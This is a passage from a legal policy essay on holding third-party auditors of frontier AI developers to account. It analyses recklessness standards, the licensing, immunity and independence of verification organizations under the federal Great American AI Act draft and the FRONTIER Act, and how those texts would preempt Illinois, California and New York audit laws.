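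Suppose the court borrows the recklessness test from securities fraud, and the state's expert testifies that any competent auditor would have asked for the records. The auditor's lawyer could reply that METR, one of the best-known groups in the field, published a review of similar claims after reading only the company's report. The judge would have no rule for deciding who is right. The lack of such a rule helped the auditors of Advanced Battery Technologies avoid liability.

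A failure that a developer called "very unlikely" can happen even if the estimate was reasonable, so the damage alone would not prove misconduct by the auditor. The state would need to show that the auditor had no proper basis for accepting the estimate, and there is no agreement on what a proper basis is.

Supporters of a recklessness rule can reply that some lapses are plain under any standard. Whatever one's theory of AI risk, an auditor should open the log before certifying the tests in it, and should not report an interview that never happened. Anthropic's survey provides a real example of a minor error that can be found without a technical standard: it counted a missing answer as a "no", which someone could catch by counting the answers. An auditor who repeated that count without checking would be careless, and one who noticed the mistake and signed anyway would be closer to reckless.

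The reply is right, and it applies beyond the obvious cases because a court can judge an auditor against her own words. METR's reviewers stated how little they had seen and how weak they found the evidence, so a reader could hardly accuse them of hiding the risk. If an auditor wrote "far from adequate" in her notes and then published a clean report, a court could compare the two without deciding how good the monitoring was. The investors in the Winstar case used Grant Thornton's file in a similar way. Putting an assurance level on the cover would also help, because an auditor who claimed AAL-2 after reading only the company's summaries would have made a false statement about her own work.

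A recklessness rule still does not reach bad judgment by an auditor who did some work and recorded no doubts. This may be the most dangerous kind of auditor, because her report looks like any other and the rule gives her a reason to keep her notes short. A regulator could reduce the problem before the science is settled by requiring a few basic steps, such as reading the original test records, repeating a sample of the tests and writing down any unresolved disagreement. An auditor who skipped one of these steps would then be violating a specific rule.

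## Federal drafts that would license auditors and override state law

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want the federal government to license the auditors of AI developers and to stop states from enforcing many of their own audit rules. They released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes it as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions".

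Neither text is law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### Licensed auditors in the June draft

Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs), an idea also found in California's SB 813. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one. The IVO would check whether the developer had followed federal transparency rules much like those of SB 53. It would also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, which Illinois does not require of its auditors.

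The audits would start within a year of enactment and recur every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The center's director could order extra audits, for example after a critical safety incident. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that IVOs could refer violations to the federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe were imminent.

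According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day, while the center could revoke an IVO's licence for material failures of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance. The auditor's state of mind would matter mainly in private lawsuits. The Cato Institute explains that a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a model it had audited unless it had engaged in "willful misconduct".

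The draft would raise the center's yearly budget from $15 million to $100 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the audit duty and the bar on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits the draft's single audit into two. It also moves the licensing of IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

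| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Whom it must hire | A competent third party, every year | The same, plus a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |
| Main question for the auditor | Did the developer follow its framework? | For the IVO: are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
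| When the duty starts | A year after enactment | For the IVO: a year after the first licence goes to an IVO with room for a client |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interests or contingent fees | For the IVO: regulations to come |
| Sanction for a bad audit | None in the bill | For the IVO: loss of licence |

The yearly audit copies the Illinois clause almost word for word, down to the developer's power to forbid note-taking. It is narrower in one respect, because the auditor checks only the framework and not the developer's other disclosures. The government would see more than Illinois does, though. A developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which appears to include the audit report. (Another clause gives the Under Secretary access on request to a redacted report, so the drafters may not have noticed the overlap.)

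An IVO would have stronger powers. The developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules on it, and both would have to keep the supporting documents for five years. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the IVO later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

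Applying an IVO's standard would be much harder than checking a log. Under that standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Equally competent IVOs might disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies a small chance of an engineered pandemic. The June draft used the same test, and *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a Canary Institute commentary on that draft, says, "The auditor certifies a balancing test, and the developer holds the scale".

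The commentary also found that the draft didn't require anyone to record which version of a model the developer had tested, so a company could assess one version and release another. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a version identifier either, though the Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation.

### Independence from a whole industry

The bill calls for IVOs to be independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", while most state rules cover only the auditor's ties to the developer under audit. Regulations would have to require IVOs to report their funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. These provisions could cover an evaluator partly owned by its client's competitor.

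Taken literally, the requirement that an independent verification organization (IVO) be independent of the industry might exclude almost everyone, because developers would choose and pay the IVOs and so provide most of their income. The Under Secretary would have to decide which payments to allow. The bill bans financial interests and contingent fees only for the yearly compliance audit. It would be safer for the statute to ban them permanently for licensed auditors, as in New York's S10373.

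The bill would also have IVOs review some of their own work. An IVO would recommend changes to a developer's framework, give an opinion on the developer's response, and assess the result six months later. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, much as a second team repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require that a different IVO do the second assessment or that developers be chosen for it at random.

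### An easily lost licence and a nearly complete immunity

The FRONTIER Act forbids an IVO to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission" in a report, but sets no fine for it. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation, counted daily, apply to developers. An IVO that lied to the Under Secretary could still face prosecution under the general federal law against knowingly and wilfully making false statements to the government.

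The rules on licences are much stricter. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding, for instance, that the IVO has broken its obligations, that its methods have become obsolete, or that a model it verified lacks adequate safeguards. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that cannot show this could lose its licence even if it was not negligent. Fathom, which developed the IVO idea, praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

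A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a business that lost $1 billion in property could not sue even an IVO that had lied. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims would have to show that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal.

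Suppose the three auditors who never opened the test log worked for licensed IVOs. All three IVOs could lose their licences, because each report contains a certification that it is accurate and complete. Only the auditor who had read the email broke the ban on knowing misrepresentation. Even she might escape a lawsuit by victims if they couldn't prove she had a wrongful purpose beyond, say, wanting to keep a client. If the three had instead done the yearly compliance audit, the bill would neither penalize them nor give them immunity.

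Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable for IVOs, since a single claim over a catastrophe could bankrupt a group of twenty people. But the bill would protect a reckless IVO from victims' claims as fully as a careful one. It would also bar negligence claims for physical injury that state courts might otherwise allow.

### Which state rules would survive

The June draft would have preempted (overridden), for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. According to DLA Piper, the draft defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". States could still have regulated how people use released models, applied their general laws and allowed common-law claims.

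The FRONTIER Act's bar on state laws is narrower than the earlier draft's but has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave in place California's law on summaries of training data, which Trahan's office lists among those the earlier draft would preempt.

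| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit duty | Displaced, at least for work before release | Displaced, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| California's AB 1405 register | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| IVO designation under California's SB 813 | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Embedded evaluators under California's AB 1 | Displaced before release; unclear afterwards | Displaced |
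| Yearly verification under New York's S10373 | Displaced, at least for work before release | Displaced |

**Illinois.** Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the Illinois Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which means replacing them with federal versions that state attorneys general could help enforce. Illinois might try to keep its audits of developers' promises about models already in use, such as promises about responding to incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the dispute would be over the word "new". Illinois could argue that a duty it created in 2026 isn't new and that Congress meant only to stop states from adding more. Developers would reply that a national standard makes little sense if Illinois can keep its own. They probably have the better argument, but Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new". Illinois's clause accepting equivalent federal law would be useful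 only if its audit duty survived.

Some companies could end up with no compulsory audit. The Illinois Act requires a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI to hire an auditor. Its three-year spending of $900 million would be too low for the FRONTIER Act to require an audit, but that Act would still stop Illinois from requiring one. The bar on state laws would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to hire their first federal auditor. If the president signed the bill in March 2028, Illinois's audit requirement could end in its first year, and no federal requirement would replace it until March 2029.

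**California's register.** AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors, so it appears to regulate a profession rather than AI development. The June draft leaves a little doubt about whether it would override AB 1405, since an audit that a developer commissions before release is arguably an act "directed by a developer". The FRONTIER Act more clearly leaves AB 1405 in place because it bars only obligations on developers.

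Federal law could narrow the register's scope without abolishing it. The register applies to audits of controls that a company needs "for compliance with state law". If federal law made SB 53's framework duty unenforceable, an audit of a frontier developer's framework might no longer be covered. The register would still apply to hiring tools, and to child safety audits under SB 1119, because the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI.

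If California extended AB 1405 to federal audits, a federally licensed IVO would have a good objection. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a non-lawyer from preparing patent applications when the federal Patent Office had authorised him. The yearly compliance auditors would have no federal licence to rely on, so California could probably require them to register.

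SB 813's IVO designation is the state rule least likely to be overridden, because it is voluntary. The designation might not matter much once a federal licence existed, and it could confuse clients, because a California IVO without a federal licence could not carry out the federal assessments.

Both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft would probably override AB 1's provisions for embedded evaluators. The FRONTIER Act specifically overrides state requirements to give outsiders access to models, weights or test results for an assessment. The June draft might have allowed evaluators who studied only released models. California could argue that the FRONTIER Act does not override AB 1's emergency orders, because an order to suspend a model is not obviously a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The June draft would have blocked such orders against models still in training.

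A court could also strike down the federal duties but leave the bar on state laws in place. The Canary commentary points out that the June draft didn't say what should happen if a court struck down only part of it. Courts usually keep the rest. If developers persuaded a court that the required disclosures were unconstitutional, states could still be barred from enforcing their own laws, with little federal oversight in their place. The FRONTIER Act has no clause to prevent this.

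### One national standard, or states first

Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks of AI cross state borders, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports both texts, warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Cato Institute also sees drawbacks in a patchwork, but it worries that the industry could influence a licensing scheme and that a three-year scheme would be unstable.

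The shortage of auditors is a better argument for overriding state law than competition with China. If Illinois, New York and California each required a different yearly report on the same framework, the few competent audit teams would spend much of their time repeating one another's work. So far, however, only Illinois requires these audits.

The Canary commentary reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the June draft's preemption clause, and that the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers answered the draft with a "hard no". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors then spent seven weeks reworking the text and narrowed its preemption, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge supports the new bill.

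The FRONTIER Act partly meets Steinhauser's test. For the biggest developers, it offers more than Illinois law does, because an IVO would judge the quality of their safeguards as well as their compliance. It offers less than AB 1 on independence, since developers would still choose their auditors. It also leaves out some companies that Illinois law covers.

Its own text also supports letting states go first. Congress could copy an audit clause because Illinois had already negotiated one, but nobody has carried out an audit under that clause. A permanent bar on state laws would fix the wording in federal law before anyone knew whether a no-notes rule ruins an audit or whether two auditors can agree on what is "material". The June draft's three-year limit was better here, although it would have ended the federal audits as well. Congress could make those audits permanent and let only the bar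 expire.

A state law that fined auditors for knowing or reckless misstatements would have a good chance of surviving the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's bar on new obligations applies to developers and its immunity for IVOs covers claims for losses from a catastrophe. The state law would also supply a penalty that the federal bill lacks.
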